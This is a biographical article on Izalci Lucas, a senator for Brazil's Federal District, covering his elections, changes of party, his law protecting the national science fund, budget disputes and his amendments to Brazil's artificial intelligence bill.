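# Izalci Lucas: accountant, federal deputy and senator for Brazil's Federal District

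## Accountant, teacher and member of the Federal District government

Izalci Lucas Ferreira (born 7 April 1956), usually called Izalci in the Brazilian press, is an accountant, former teacher and politician from Brazil's Federal District, the territory around the capital, Brasília. He has sat in the Senate since February 2019, now for the Liberal Party. Senado Federal's *Izalci Lucas*, his official profile, lists him as first deputy leader of a bloc of parties called Vanguarda. He served earlier in the Federal District's legislature, in the term that began in 2003, and in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, from 2008 to 2019. By his own account, he was also twice the Federal District's secretary of science and technology. In October 2026 he was again elected to the Chamber of Deputies, as Mouhamad reported in *Câmara tem renovação de 50% e nenhuma mulher eleita pelo DF*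 (2026). He moves there in February 2027, when his Senate term ends.

### Government and representation in the Federal District

Brazil's 26 states are divided into municipalities, each with a mayor and a council. The Federal District has no municipalities, so its governor also does a mayor's work, and its legislature, the Legislative Chamber, passes both state-level and municipal laws. Voters elect 24 district deputies to the Legislative Chamber and eight federal deputies to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PL amplia espaço no DF e elege oito parlamentares para os Legislativos* (2026). The governor picks a secretary to head each department, such as education or science and technology, and can dismiss them at will.

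Brasília became the capital in 1960, and for a generation the federal government chose who ran it. The Legislative Chamber (Câmara Legislativa do Distrito Federal) says in its own history that the new capital had to fight for its independence. Part of that fight took place in Congress. *Senadores DF*, the Federal Senate's study of how the territory came to have senators, covers a 1984 constitutional amendment on the Federal District's representation. Deputy Albérico Cordeiro and some colleagues proposed the only change to it, which also concerned how the district should be represented. Residents first voted for members of Congress in 1986, when Izalci was thirty, and for a governor and district deputies in 1990.

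Much of the Federal District's money still comes from the federal government through a transfer called the Constitutional Fund, which helps pay for police, health and schools. Leandro Gabiati, a political scientist, told Mouhamad that the eight deputies elected in 2026 would have to be pragmatic about protecting it, whatever their ideology. The deputies have little ideology in common, as three belong to the Liberal Party and three to left-wing alliances.

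Each state and the Federal District has three senators, who serve eight-year terms. Elections every four years alternate between filling one and two of these seats. Izalci entered the Senate after a two-seat election. Congresso em Foco's *Senado dá posse ao senador mais jovem da história e outros 53* counted 54 senators who took office that day, two thirds of the house, while the other 27 continued their terms. Before taking the oath, the new senators had to have on file a diploma from the electoral courts certifying their election, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *1ª Reunião Preparatória* (2019).

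Federal deputies serve four years and are elected by proportional representation. Officials divide the valid votes by the number of seats (eight in the Federal District) to get a quotient. A party's list earns a seat for each full quotient in its combined vote, and the remaining seats are allocated through further rounds of division. Within the list, the seats go to the candidates with the most personal votes. A well-known politician can lose because too many of the party's votes went to other candidates, or because the list as a whole did badly. Fred Linhares, of the Republicanos party, received 165,358 votes in 2022, the second-highest total in the Federal District. In 2026 he received 48,594, and his party's only seat went to Julio Cesar.

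That result made Linhares a substitute (*suplente*), a candidate who missed a seat but takes one when an elected member of the same list leaves or goes on leave. Substitutes often take seats because Brazil's constitution allows deputies to keep theirs while serving as a minister or secretary, and new governments regularly appoint deputies to these posts. Jornal da Câmara (2011), the Chamber's own newspaper, counted 38 of the 513 deputies on leave, with substitutes in their places, before the end of the first month of that term. It also found 29 members who had no substitute from their own party. At the time, parties could run joint lists, so a seat could pass to a different party without voters having a say. Izalci himself first entered the Chamber in April 2008, in the second year of a term. Senators also have substitutes, but theirs stand on the same ticket as the senator.

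Most of the detailed work on a bill happens in committees. *Novo comando das comissões permanentes na Câmara dos Deputados e no Senado* (2023), a guide from ANFIP, an association of federal tax auditors, says their constitutional tasks include debating and voting on bills, holding public hearings and summoning ministers to give information. Permanent committees cover a field, such as education or science, while temporary ones are formed for a single task and then dissolved. Izalci's Senado Federal profile lists six short memberships of such temporary committees from his years as a federal deputy, each tied to one presidential veto. One lasted only from 2 to 21 July 2014.

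For each bill, a committee has a rapporteur (*relator*), the member who reports on it, recommends which amendments to accept and drafts the text for the vote. Any other member can file amendments, but filing takes little effort and most amendments depend on the rapporteur's recommendation. A long list of amendments is therefore evidence of what a politician wanted, but isn't by itself evidence of influence.

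### Schooling and teaching

The fullest account of Izalci's early life is his own, in a speech about the people who had taught him. He gave it on 22 October 2021 to open a Senate session in honour of Teachers' Day that he had requested and was chairing. Senado Federal's *140ª Sessão Especial* (2021) contains the transcript. The ceremonial occasion and friendly audience are reasons to read the tributes with some caution, but the speech is specific about names and schools.

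He started school at the Grupo Escolar Ribeiro Pena in Araújos, the town in Minas Gerais where he was born. His parents lived in the countryside, so he boarded in town with the family of Maria da Conceição Santos, who helped him with his homework. He then went to a seminary, where he recalled learning about culture and art from a priest's singing classes. After the move to Brasília, he attended the Ginásio do Guará, a school in a district outside the planned city centre, and then the Pré-Universitário, where he worked and studied at the same time. His history teacher there later became secretary of education.

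"I began my life as a teacher," he told the session (in Portuguese). He said he had taught in higher education and in basic education, which in Brazil runs from nursery to the end of secondary school. He gave no dates and did not name the schools or colleges, so it is hard to tell how long teaching was his main job. He suggested that he kept teaching alongside his later profession, saying he became an accountant and auditor "and always a teacher".

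Representatives of both private schools and their teachers vouched for his interest in education. Amábile Pacios, vice-president of the national federation of private schools, said that education was not just political speech for him. Rodrigo de Paula, a director of the union for private-school teachers in the Federal District, said that he had always remained an educator as a senator. Both spoke as allies who had dealt with him for years, and neither mentioned him holding any post in their organisations.

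De Paula estimated that in the days of the Pré-Universitário, teachers in the Federal District earned on average ten times the minimum wage, in public and private schools alike, and that by 2021 they earned less than twice the minimum wage. This comparison comes from a union official, and it exaggerates the fall because the minimum wage rose a good deal in real terms over that period. Still, teaching was probably a better-paid start for a young man from a rural family, like Izalci, than it would be now.

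### Accounting

Izalci told the same session that he had taken a degree and a postgraduate qualification before he became an accountant and auditor. Six months earlier, at a session for Accountants' Day that he had also requested, he described himself as an accountant "by training and profession". The transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *36ª Sessão Especial* (2021), also shows Zulmir Breda addressing him as "senator and accountant". Breda was then president of the Federal Accounting Council, which regulates the profession, so his description is better evidence than Izalci's own.

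Breda used the Portuguese term *contador* for Izalci. Brazilian accountancy has had two grades, the *contador*, who holds a degree, and the technician, who does not. Breda, as head of the regulator, would know the difference, and Izalci himself thanked graduates and technicians separately in his speech. Maria Clara Bugarim, a former president of the council, also greeted him as a member of the profession.

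Izalci sometimes appears in English as a former "business contractor", which may be a misreading of *contador*. His official Senate profile gives no profession, but his own account and Breda's agree that he worked as an accountant. He could also have run a business, as accountants often do. He did not mention his clients or the dates of his practice in his speeches at either session.

Breda thanked Izalci for being open to the requests that the council sent to his office and for having defended accountants' interests earlier, as a federal deputy. He did not mention Izalci holding any office in the council or its regional branches. Their main concern that day was a request about fines over the GFIP, a form on which employers report payroll contributions. After a deal with the government, the Senate had passed a bill to cancel such fines, and the bill was waiting in the Chamber of Deputies.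 Izalci complained that the government was now working against it there. He had asked the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, to raise the bill with the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira.

Breda put the accounting profession at more than 516,000 people and 75,000 firms across the country, which makes it a useful constituency for a politician. Izalci already had a trade when he entered party politics. He told Correio Braziliense (2024) that he first joined a party, the Brazilian Social Democracy Party (PSDB), in the 1990s.

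### In the Federal District government, and across the table from it

Izalci served twice as secretary of science and technology, a job that involves managing staff and contracts and spending a budget on the governor's behalf. Legislators do not get this experience from committee work, and senators can allocate money but do not control how it is spent. He later drew on his time as secretary in the debate over Brazil's artificial intelligence bill.

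Members of Congress can direct federal money to particular projects through budget amendments. Izalci told the Teachers' Day session in 2021 that he had used them to send R$35 million to the Federal District for school repairs and equipment, including roofs, toilets, sports courts, wiring and plumbing. He said the local government had received the money, and asked why nobody had done the repairs while the pandemic kept classrooms empty. He was angrier still about a new school in Vila Planalto, a neighbourhood of Brasília. He had fought for three years to have it rebuilt and to keep the funds from lapsing, and the building had apparently failed in the first rain.

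These charges came from a politician outside the government he was accusing, and the session's listed guests included no one from it. But De Paula, the union director, backed the broader complaint. He said some public-school pupils in the Federal District had gone almost two years without classes and blamed the local government for failing to reorganise.

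## Elections and changes of party

Izalci won five of the seven elections he contested between 2002 and 2026. He has sat in three legislatures but has never been governor of the Federal District, the office he most wanted.

| Election | Office sought | Party at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | District deputy | PSDB or Liberal Front Party | Won |
| 2006 | Federal deputy | Probably Liberal Front Party | Substitute, seated in April 2008 |
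| 2010 | Federal deputy | Party of the Republic, now the Liberal Party | Won |
| 2014 | Federal deputy | PSDB | Won |
| 2018 | Senator | PSDB | Won the second of two seats, with 399,297 votes |
| 2022 | Governor | PSDB | Sixth, with about 70,500 votes |
| 2026 | Federal deputy | Liberal Party | Won |

### From the Legislative Chamber to the Senate

His term as a district deputy ran from February 2003 to February 2007. He entered the Chamber of Deputies partway through a term, on 29 April 2008. He almost certainly ran in 2006 and came in as a substitute, because Brazil holds a by-election for a vacant seat in the Chamber only if the list has no substitute left. He won full terms in 2010 and 2014. He told Correio Braziliense that he was also president of his party in 2010, presumably of its Federal District branch, and a leader in the PSDB's coalition by 2014.

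The 2018 Senate election filled two seats. Each voter chose two different candidates, and the two with the most votes won without a run-off. Leila Barros, a former volleyball player, came first and Izalci second. His 399,297 votes were far more than a federal deputy needs, partly because people could vote for him without giving up their favourite. Challengers also did unusually well across the country. Only eight of the 32 senators who sought another term that year kept their seats, according to Senado Notícias' *Em 2027, Senado terá 40 senadores novos e 14 reeleitos* (2026).

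### Sixth place in 2022

Izalci and Barros, the two senators elected in 2018, both ran for governor in 2022, halfway through their eight-year terms. Both lost badly and returned to the Senate. The sitting governor, Ibaneis Rocha, won in the first round. Brasil de Fato reported that Barros finished fifth with 4.81% and Izalci sixth with 4.27%, behind Coronel Moreno, a retired colonel whose 5.69% it called the surprise of the race. Izalci did slightly worse than his average in the territory's first electoral zone, where he received 1,991 votes, or 3.42%, according to TRE-DF's *Resultado de votação por Zona Eleitoral* (2022), the electoral court's official count.

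Izalci had lost more than four fifths of his 2018 vote. When Correio Braziliense asked him about it in March 2024, he blamed problems inside the party federations that nobody had resolved locally. The PSDB had formed a federation with a smaller party, Cidadania, which meant that the two had to act as one party nationwide for at least four years and their local branches had to agree on candidates. A quarrel between them could well have hurt his campaign, but he gave no details, and Barros, whose party belonged to no federation, did hardly any better. The simpler explanation is that many people who had given him one of their two Senate votes did not choose him when they had only one vote and a strong incumbent was running.

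### Which parties, and under which names

Izalci is usually listed as a member of the PSDB from 1998 to 2002, the Democrats until 2010, the Liberal Party until 2014, the PSDB again until 2024, and the Liberal Party since then. Two of these names are anachronisms. The Democrats were called the Liberal Front Party until 2007, and the Liberal Party was called the Party of the Republic when Izalci won his seat for it in 2010. An older Liberal Party and a smaller partner had merged to form the Party of the Republic in 2006, and it went back to the name Liberal Party in 2019.

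Some of the dates must also be slightly wrong, because electoral law at the time required candidates to have belonged to their party for a year before the vote. To run as he did, Izalci had to be in the Party of the Republic by October 2009 and back in the PSDB by October 2013. His party in the 2002 election is uncertain. Under the same rule, he could have run for the PSDB and left it afterwards, or changed parties the year before.

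A report in Correio Braziliense's *Proibida saidinha de presos* (2024) instead dates his PSDB membership from 1997 and has him moving directly to the Party of the Republic in 2010, with no mention of the Democrats. Izalci also left them out when he summarized his party history that week. The longer list is still more likely to be right, because a newspaper summary or a politician's short answer can easily omit a party, while eight years in the Democrats are unlikely to have been listed by mistake.

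In 2024 he rejoined a party he had belonged to before, and he told the newspaper that it was not a strange party to him. Its politics, however, had changed a great deal. In 2010, as the Party of the Republic, it belonged to the national coalition that elected Dilma Rousseff, of the left-wing Workers' Party. Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president from 2019 to 2022, joined only in 2021 and made it the main party of his movement.

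### Leaving the PSDB

In June 2023 Izalci was the PSDB's leader in the Senate and described himself as a moderate opponent of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the Workers' Party. In his interview in Congresso em Foco's *Lula se comprometeu a vetar corte de R$ 87 bi* (2023), he said he had told Lula that he would vote for measures that were good for Brazil and oppose only the bad ones. He said the PSDB had never wanted things to get worse for the sake of opposition. He also played down his past as a deputy leader of Bolsonaro's government, pointing out that he had given up the post in its second year.

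Nine months later he announced that he was joining Bolsonaro's party. He could keep his seat because Brazil's rule that deputies can lose their seats for changing party does not apply to senators.

He gave his ideological reasons for leaving the PSDB in the March 2024 interview with Correio Braziliense. He praised the party for the Real Plan, which ended Brazil's very high inflation in the 1990s, and for its rules on public spending. But he said he had been driven away by its closeness to the Workers' Party and the left, which he accused of keeping the poor dependent on aid and of promoting drugs, abortion and the break-up of the family. In February 2023 he had backed Rogério Marinho, the Liberal Party's candidate for president of the Senate, against Rodrigo Pacheco, which is some evidence that he was already moving to the right. His convictions can therefore help to explain why he chose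 the Liberal Party, but they explain less well why he left when he did, or why he had defended the PSDB's moderate line as its leader only nine months before.

The PSDB's decline gave him a more practical reason to leave. It had won no Senate seats in 2022 and had not run a presidential candidate. Two of its four remaining senators, Mara Gabrilli and Alessandro Vieira, left in 2023, so the party lost the leadership office it had been entitled to since its foundation in 1988. By early 2024 Izalci was leading a group of two. Congresso em Foco's *Izalci deixa PSDB e vai para o PL* reported that he had been discussing the move since 2023, and that party leaders were not surprised and took it well. His departure therefore seems unlikely to have been a sudden break over principle.

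Plínio Valério was then the PSDB's only senator until 2025, when two others joined. He told Congresso em Foco's *Os senadores* that this gave the party the three senators it needed for a leadership post again. The decline explains why a PSDB senator would want to leave, but not why Izalci chose the Liberal Party, since Gabrilli and Vieira went to centrist parties.

Izalci moved to the Liberal Party when he did because he wanted to be governor. When he announced the move, Correio Braziliense reported that he planned to run in 2026 and hoped to have Michelle Bolsonaro, the former president's wife, on his ticket as candidate for either the Senate or vice-governor. He also expected support from the PSDB's Federal District branch, which his son then headed. He said the Liberal Party had television time and a strong organisation, and that voters in the Federal District were on the right. He claimed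 that Jair Bolsonaro had won almost 70% of the vote there, which was true of the 2018 run-off but not of 2022, when the figure was about 59%. He also said the PSDB had restricted some of the positions he could take.

Days later, when the same newspaper asked whether the Liberal Party had a plan for him, he answered, "For me, no," and criticised people in government who thought only about the 2026 elections. But by November, in the interview printed alongside Campos (2024) in *Eixo Capital*, he said that his goal was to be governor, that he had no "plan B" and that he had joined the party on the understanding that he would be its candidate. He said that Bolsonaro, Marinho and the party's national president, Valdemar Costa Neto, had taken part in the talks.

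The evidence for the promise is Izalci's own word, and he had an interest in making it public, since a party finds it harder to drop a candidate it is known to have accepted. The promise is still plausible because the Liberal Party stood to gain from his move, which raised its number of senators from 12 to 13 when it was trying to overtake the largest party, which had 15. Congresso em Foco explained that a larger group would have more bargaining power over committee posts and places on the Senate's governing board. The promise also fits his earlier changes of party, which came before the elections of 2010 and 2014. His convictions may have made him comfortable in the Liberal Party, but the governorship best explains why he moved in 2024.

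### The 2026 election

The plan already had a weak point in November 2024, because the Liberal Party also wanted to run Michelle Bolsonaro and the federal deputy Bia Kicis for the two Senate seats. Campos and her fellow interviewer asked Izalci whether one party could run candidates for both seats and the governorship. He thought it could, and that the two women would even make things easier. But he also said he still had to build alliances, and a party that keeps both Senate places for itself has little to offer its allies except the governorship.

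A year later, ABC Dados' *Pesquisa de Opinião* (2025), a poll taken from 12 to 15 November, put Izalci fourth for governor with 9%. Celina Leão, Rocha's deputy, led with 27%, followed by the former governor José Roberto Arruda with 20% and Leandro Grass, the runner-up in 2022, with 12%. Izalci's share was about twice what he won in 2022 but only a third of Leão's, and she was competing with him for voters on the right.

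He did not run for governor in 2026. By August he was a candidate for the Chamber of Deputies, according to Senado Notícias' *Três senadores concorrem ao cargo de deputado; quatro buscam a suplência* (2026). Only one other senator was attempting the same move. Running again for the Senate would have meant taking one of the places meant for Michelle Bolsonaro and Kicis, who went on to win both seats, according to Ribeiro (2026), in *Psolista contraria tendência e é eleito deputado federal mais votado do DF*. It would have been risky anyway, as 18 of the 32 senators who sought re-election across the country lost. A place on a strong party list for the Chamber was a step down in rank but gave him a better chance of staying in Congress.

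On 4 October Izalci won one of the Liberal Party's three seats. Mouhamad (2026) reported in *Bancada do DF renova metade das vagas e não elege mulheres* that the other two went to Alberto Fraga, who led the party's list with 118,579 votes, and Thiago Manzoni, a district deputy. Leão and Grass advanced to a run-off for governor on 25 October. In *Bancada do DF tem renovação com quatro parlamentares em lados opostos*, Izalci and other newly elected deputies told Alves (2026) how they planned to help their allies win it.

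## Positions on education, research funding and taxation

Izalci's clearest influence on federal law was in science funding. In May 2020, as a PSDB senator, he filed the bill that became Complementary Law 177 of 2021, which barred the government from withholding money from Brazil's national science fund. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei Complementar n° 135, de 2020* (2020), the official record of the bill, lists him as its author. His work on schools and on the Federal District's share of the federal budget also largely concerned funding.

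### How governments held back the science fund

The National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT) dates from 1969 and supports research and innovation in every field. *FNDCT liberado* (Fazzio, Val and colleagues, 2021), a booklet from the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, describes it as the country's main tool for financing them. Its income comes from charges on particular industries, including a share of oil royalties. The largest source is the CIDE, a levy on payments that companies make abroad for technology. Finep, a federal agency, runs the fund, giving grants to universities, research institutes and companies and making loans for innovation.

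Earmarking restricts what the government can buy with this money, but does not force it to spend any. According to *Previsão de arrecadação*, a note from the federal research institute Ipea, governments from the 2000s onwards held money back by freezing spending during the year or by placing it in a contingency reserve in the budget, where no agency could use it. Whatever the fund had not spent by December did not carry over, and improved the primary balance, which is government revenue minus spending before interest on debt. Industries therefore kept paying money meant for research, but the Treasury used much of it to reduce the deficit. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A sigh of relief* reports that researchers could draw on only a fraction of the fund's allocation in the five years before 2021.

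Izalci's bill banned both the freezes and the reserves. It also let the fund carry over unspent money each year and earn interest on it. The version that Congress passed would also have released the money reserved in 2020.

Another senator, Lasier Martins, had filed a related bill in 2015. The Senate considered the two together and rejected his. Otto Alencar, the rapporteur, accepted two of the first seven amendments to Izalci's bill, one from Jaques Wagner of the Workers' Party and one from Jayme Campos of the Democrats. He rejected one from Leila Barros, Izalci's fellow senator from the Federal District. The Senate approved the bill by 71 votes to 1 in August 2020. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in December by 385 to 18, according to *Interesse público requer derrubada dos vetos do Presidente da República* (2021), an appeal to members of Congress to overturn the president's subsequent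 vetoes.

### The vetoes

President Bolsonaro, whose government Izalci had served as a deputy leader, signed the law on 12 January 2021 but vetoed its ban on contingency reserves and its release of the 2020 money. Brasil de Fato reported that the vetoes affected about R$4.8 billion for 2021 and R$4.2 billion from 2020.

The president's economic advisers had recommended both vetoes. They argued that the law would add unplanned spending and break the cap that a 2016 constitutional amendment had placed on federal spending for twenty years, and that releasing the 2020 money at once would force other departments to cancel projects. Some experts told Pesquisa FAPESP that there was no such danger, because the science ministry's budget already counted everything the fund collected. This seems to overlook that money held in reserve is not spent, so releasing it under a fixed cap leaves less room for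 other spending. Congress had voted almost unanimously to accept that trade-off.

Scientists, universities and industry lobbied Congress for months, and a petition gathered more than 130,000 signatures. On 17 March 2021 Congress overturned the veto on reserves, with 457 votes in favour according to MCTI (2021), a science ministry bulletin. Izalci called it a historic day and said Brazil could not make a COVID-19 vaccine without research. But party leaders had agreed to let the other veto stand, so the R$4.2 billion from 2020 remained unavailable.

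Izalci was still worried about the fund's 2021 money. When the Senate voted on that year's budget on the night of 25 March, Bolsonaro had not yet promulgated the restored text, and the budget allowed the fund's income to be withheld. Izalci raised a point of order asking Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, to see to the promulgation immediately, and warned that the budget might otherwise run into obstacles (Congresso Nacional, *7ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota*, 2021). Pacheco replied that Bolsonaro had until the following afternoon and promised to act if he missed that deadline. Bolsonaro promulgated the text the next day (MCTI, 2022).

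### What has happened to the fund since

The law did not protect the fund for long. Later in 2021 the Senate's science committee held a hearing on two budget bills that could take R$2.7 billion from it. Then, on 29 August 2022, Bolsonaro issued a provisional decree, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. The Senate's budget advisers described how the decree worked in Senado Federal's *Nota Técnica de Adequação Orçamentária e Financeira nº 45/2022* (2022). Complementary Law 177 had written its ban on reserves into an ordinary law of 2007, and the decree amended that law to replace the ban with a ceiling of R$5.555 billion for 2022. The ceiling would be 58% of the fund's expected income in 2023 and rise in steps to 100% in 2027.

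The government again cited the spending cap. It said that, in its experience, every R$1 released to the fund meant blocking R$1 elsewhere, including in other parts of the science ministry. Izalci was not persuaded. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of a hearing that October, he said that Congress should already have sent the decree back, which would have meant refusing to consider it.

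Congress never approved the decree. Congresso em Foco's *Primeira batalha de Luciana Santos* (2023) reported that the first task of Lula's new science minister would be to recover the R$5 billion the sector had lost. In 2023 the fund had its whole budget available for the first time in eight years, according to MCTI's *Plano Anual de Investimentos* (2024). Its grant budget in 2025 was more than two and a half times the 2022 limit, without adjusting for inflation.

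| Year | Money available to the fund | Part for grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | R$5.6 billion, under the decree | R$2.8 billion |
| 2024 | R$12.7 billion | R$6.4 billion |
| 2025 | R$14.7 billion, before extra money for loans | R$7.3 billion |

The FNDCT's management report (FNDCT, 2026) shows that the fund used its entire grant budget in 2025. About half of the grant payments went to universities, research institutes and their foundations, 15% to companies, and 12% to CNPq, the federal agency that funds scholarships and research. One new agreement, worth R$470 million, was for AI tools for land and environmental data. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Investimento público em ciência e tecnologia cresce 30% no país* (2026), the science ministry attributed the 30% growth in public investment in science and technology partly to the fund's recovery.

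Izalci's law partly explains the recovery. It made full spending the default, so Bolsonaro needed a decree to keep withholding money, and the decree expired. But the law was already in force in 2022, when the money was still withheld, and the recovery came only under a government that wanted to spend it.

The fund also still collects more than it can spend. It took in R$17.6 billion in 2025, 20% more than the budget had projected, and had ended 2024 with a surplus of R$22 billion. The 2021 law lets it keep that surplus. But in 2023 Congress replaced the old cap with the fiscal framework, which limits how fast federal spending can grow. Carvalho, the rapporteur of a later bill on the fund, wrote that the framework restricts the fund indirectly.

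Jaques Wagner introduced that bill, which became law in August 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 847, de 2025* (2025). It allows Finep to lend the surplus without counting the loans against the framework's limit. It also exempts the surplus from the rule that limited loans to half of the fund's money, as MundoCoop explained. The government then opened R$16 billion of extra credit for loans. This helps companies that can repay, but does little for university laboratories that have no products to sell.

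In its motion *Moção contra o arcabouço fiscal aplicado aos investimentos em CTI* (2026), the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science (SBPC) calls on Congress to remove science from the fiscal framework altogether. The science ministry has approved a strategy that would shield research money from freezes, according to Machado da Costa's *Ciência busca escapar do teto enquanto Durigan promete apertá-lo* (2026).

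Two tax questions also affect what the fund can do. One is the CIDE, which the Supreme Court narrowly upheld after companies challenged it. Appeals were still possible when the fund's council discussed the case in 2025, according to minutes on gov.br. The other is the quota on researchers' tax-free imports of supplies. A joint note from the scientific society and the Academy of Sciences (SBPC e ABC, 2026) put the 2025 quota at 57% of its level two years earlier. Laboratories could therefore have a larger grant and still struggle to import what they needed.

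### Education

In education policy, Izalci has focused mostly on money and facilities. In his 2021 Teachers' Day speech, he said he had directed budget amendments to 15 nurseries in the Federal District, on top of R$35 million for school repairs, and had fought for broadband in schools. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he also said he had been rapporteur of the permanent Fundeb, which pools federal, state and municipal money for public schools. Congress made Fundeb permanent in 2020 through a constitutional amendment, then passed a law to implement it. Each had its own rapporteurs, and he did not say which text he meant.

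He also listed the reform of upper-secondary education among his causes, and praised it for bringing vocational and technical courses into schools. The reform, which the federal government started by decree in 2016, reduced the time for subjects that all pupils study and let them choose a specialised track for the rest. Pupils occupied schools in protest, and critics argued that poorer schools would offer few tracks, leaving their pupils little real choice. In 2024 Congress accepted part of this criticism and raised the time for common subjects from a maximum of 1,800 hours over three years to 2,400 for most pupils, but it kept the technical courses that Izalci favoured.

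Priscila Cruz, president of the campaign group Todos pela Educação, spoke after him at the 2021 session. She praised his work in the congressional education caucus, but her own priorities were better initial training for teachers, an attractive career and full-time posts at a single school. She said that fine speeches had to turn into well-designed policy. Budget amendments can pay to fix a leaking roof, but they are a poor way to improve teachers' careers, because salaries have to be paid every year and an amendment provides money only once.

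A bill he introduced in 2019 would set national rules for free student travel passes. About six years later, the Senate's economic affairs committee put it on its agenda with a favourable report from Sérgio Petecão, but removed it without a vote, according to the Senado Federal.

### The Constitutional Fund and the R$87 billion

The fiscal framework also threatened the Constitutional Fund, a federal transfer to the Federal District. The fund was worth R$22.9 billion in 2023, including R$10.2 billion for security, and grew each year in line with federal revenue. Claudio Cajado, the framework's rapporteur in the Chamber, added a clause that placed the fund under the new limits. Its growth could then be no more than 70% of revenue growth, or 2.5% a year above inflation.

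Izalci became the main spokesman for the Federal District's members of Congress in the talks. He complained to Congresso em Foco that Cajado had inserted the clause overnight, and said Lula had promised him to have it removed or to veto it. If the clause were removed, he would have no objection to the framework on that point, and he thought a flawed framework was better than none. He also wanted a debate about its effect on Fundeb.

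The Federal District's government claimed that the clause would cost it R$87 billion over ten years, nearly four years of the transfer at its 2023 value. The Chamber's own budget office put the loss at R$17 billion, or about nine months of the transfer. The estimates probably differ because they rest on different assumptions about growth in federal revenue, and small differences add up over a decade. If the transfer grew by 5% a year instead of 6%, the Federal District would lose about R$17.5 billion over ten years. If it grew by 6% instead of 10%, the loss would be about R$82 billion. The larger estimate therefore seems to require either very fast revenue growth or a very tight limit, and it came from the party with the most to gain from a high number.

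The limit was defensible because the Federal District has the highest income per head in Brazil, and each exemption from the framework leaves less room for everything still under it. Rui Costa, Lula's chief of staff, made the case badly when he called Brasília a "fantasy island", and later apologised. Izalci replied that the capital was more than its ministries, and suggested that Costa spend a weekend visiting Sol Nascente, Estrutural and other poor communities.

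Congress exempted the Constitutional Fund from the limits in the final law. Izalci shares the credit with the territory's governor, several former governors and a delegation ranging from the left-wing Psol to the Liberal Party. The law does not exempt science spending, so the framework still restricts the research fund he had tried to protect two years earlier.

### Committee work and votes as a federal deputy

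Senado Federal's minutes list Izalci among the senators present at the science committee's 2021 hearing on the R$2.7 billion and at its hearing on the decree on 26 October 2022. According to Senado Federal (2025), by 9 December 2025 he was attending the economic affairs committee, which handles tax and public finance. He also served there as rapporteur of a bill on sports projects, which he recommended with two amendments.

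In his last years as a federal deputy, he usually sided with the centre-right majority. In April 2016 he voted to send Dilma Rousseff's impeachment to the Senate on charges that she had broken budget rules. Her supporters called the process a coup because they thought the charges were too slight to justify removing an elected president. The Senate removed her that August.

In 2017 prosecutors charged President Michel Temer with corruption. The Supreme Court could try him only if two thirds of the Chamber of Deputies agreed. Izalci voted against letting the case go ahead, and the Chamber blocked it while Temer was in office. Izalci also voted for that year's labour reform, which let collective agreements override many legal rules on working conditions and made union dues voluntary. Its supporters said it would encourage companies to hire, while unions said it would leave workers with less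 protection and bargaining power.

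## The artificial intelligence bill: his amendments and the objections

Izalci filed 22 amendments to Bill 2338, which would regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Only three senators filed more, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill. The rapporteur accepted ten of Izalci's amendments in whole or in part, and at least three of those ten reduced the duties the bill placed on companies.

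Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the bill in May 2023, after a commission of jurists had spent a year on preparatory work. In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee, the AI committee, to examine it and related bills, according to the June 2024 report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes of the Liberal Party. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024) lists Izalci as an alternate, a member who can vote when a full member is away. He had already spoken at a hearing in October 2023, whose minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião* (2023), list only him and Alan Rick as present besides the chair.

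### How the bill sorts AI systems

Bill 2338 bans AI systems that it classes as an excessive risk. Vilela, in the Brasília newspaper BSB Capital, gave as examples systems that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes. The ban also covers systems made to produce child sexual abuse material and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition in public places. The bill allows high-risk systems but sets stricter requirements for them, such as an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents a system's risks to people's rights and the measures taken against those risks. Other systems face only general requirements. The risk level depends more on a system's use than on its technology. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explained that facial recognition could be low-risk for unlocking a phone but high-risk for mass surveillance.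 Regulators can add uses to the high-risk list, so senators argued about both what it should include and how freely regulators could extend it.

### What Izalci wanted from the law

Izalci explained his position in a short speech on 5 December 2024, when the AI committee approved Gomes's text (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). Much of the speech was praise for Gomes, a former colleague in the Chamber of Deputies. Izalci also said that other countries had been working on the subject for years and that Brazil was late. He said Brazil could not legislate with only itself in mind, and that if it failed to prepare, it would depend on what happened abroad.

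He had focused on keeping the bill from restricting technological innovation, a concern he linked to his two terms as secretary of science and technology. He thought the final text had dealt with it. He also said the law really needed a paragraph allowing weekly changes, because AI was changing every minute.

The European Union's AI Act also regulates by risk and puts substantial duties on high-risk systems, while the United States had no comparable federal law in 2024. A senator who wanted Brazil to keep in step with other countries could have pointed to either, so Izalci's amendments are better evidence of how strict he wanted the law to be.

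In this speech he did not mention severe or catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or escaping human control. The harms his colleagues raised that day were mostly deepfakes, unfair dismissals and the unpaid use of artists' work.

### The ten amendments that Gomes accepted

Izalci thanked Gomes for accepting ten amendments, and the official list supports that number. The list puts amendment 183 under both "accepted" and "partly accepted", but Gomes described it as accepted when he explained his decision.

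| Filed in 2024 | Accepted | Partly accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 38 | None | 37, 39, 40 |
| 3 July | 104, 108 | 105, 106, 107, 109 | None |
| 9 July | None | None | 137 to 141 |
| 2 December | 183 | 185, 187 | 181, 182, 184, 186 |

Gomes accepted, at least in part, 84 (43%) of the 194 amendments that senators did not withdraw. Izalci's rate was similar, at 45%. He had more amendments accepted than most senators mainly because he filed more.

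Gomes explained five of the ten amendments at the committee's last two meetings. He had dealt with the other five, 38 and 105 to 108, in earlier written reports. The effect of those five is less clear, and the official record describes 38 only as "Amendment 2" to the bill.

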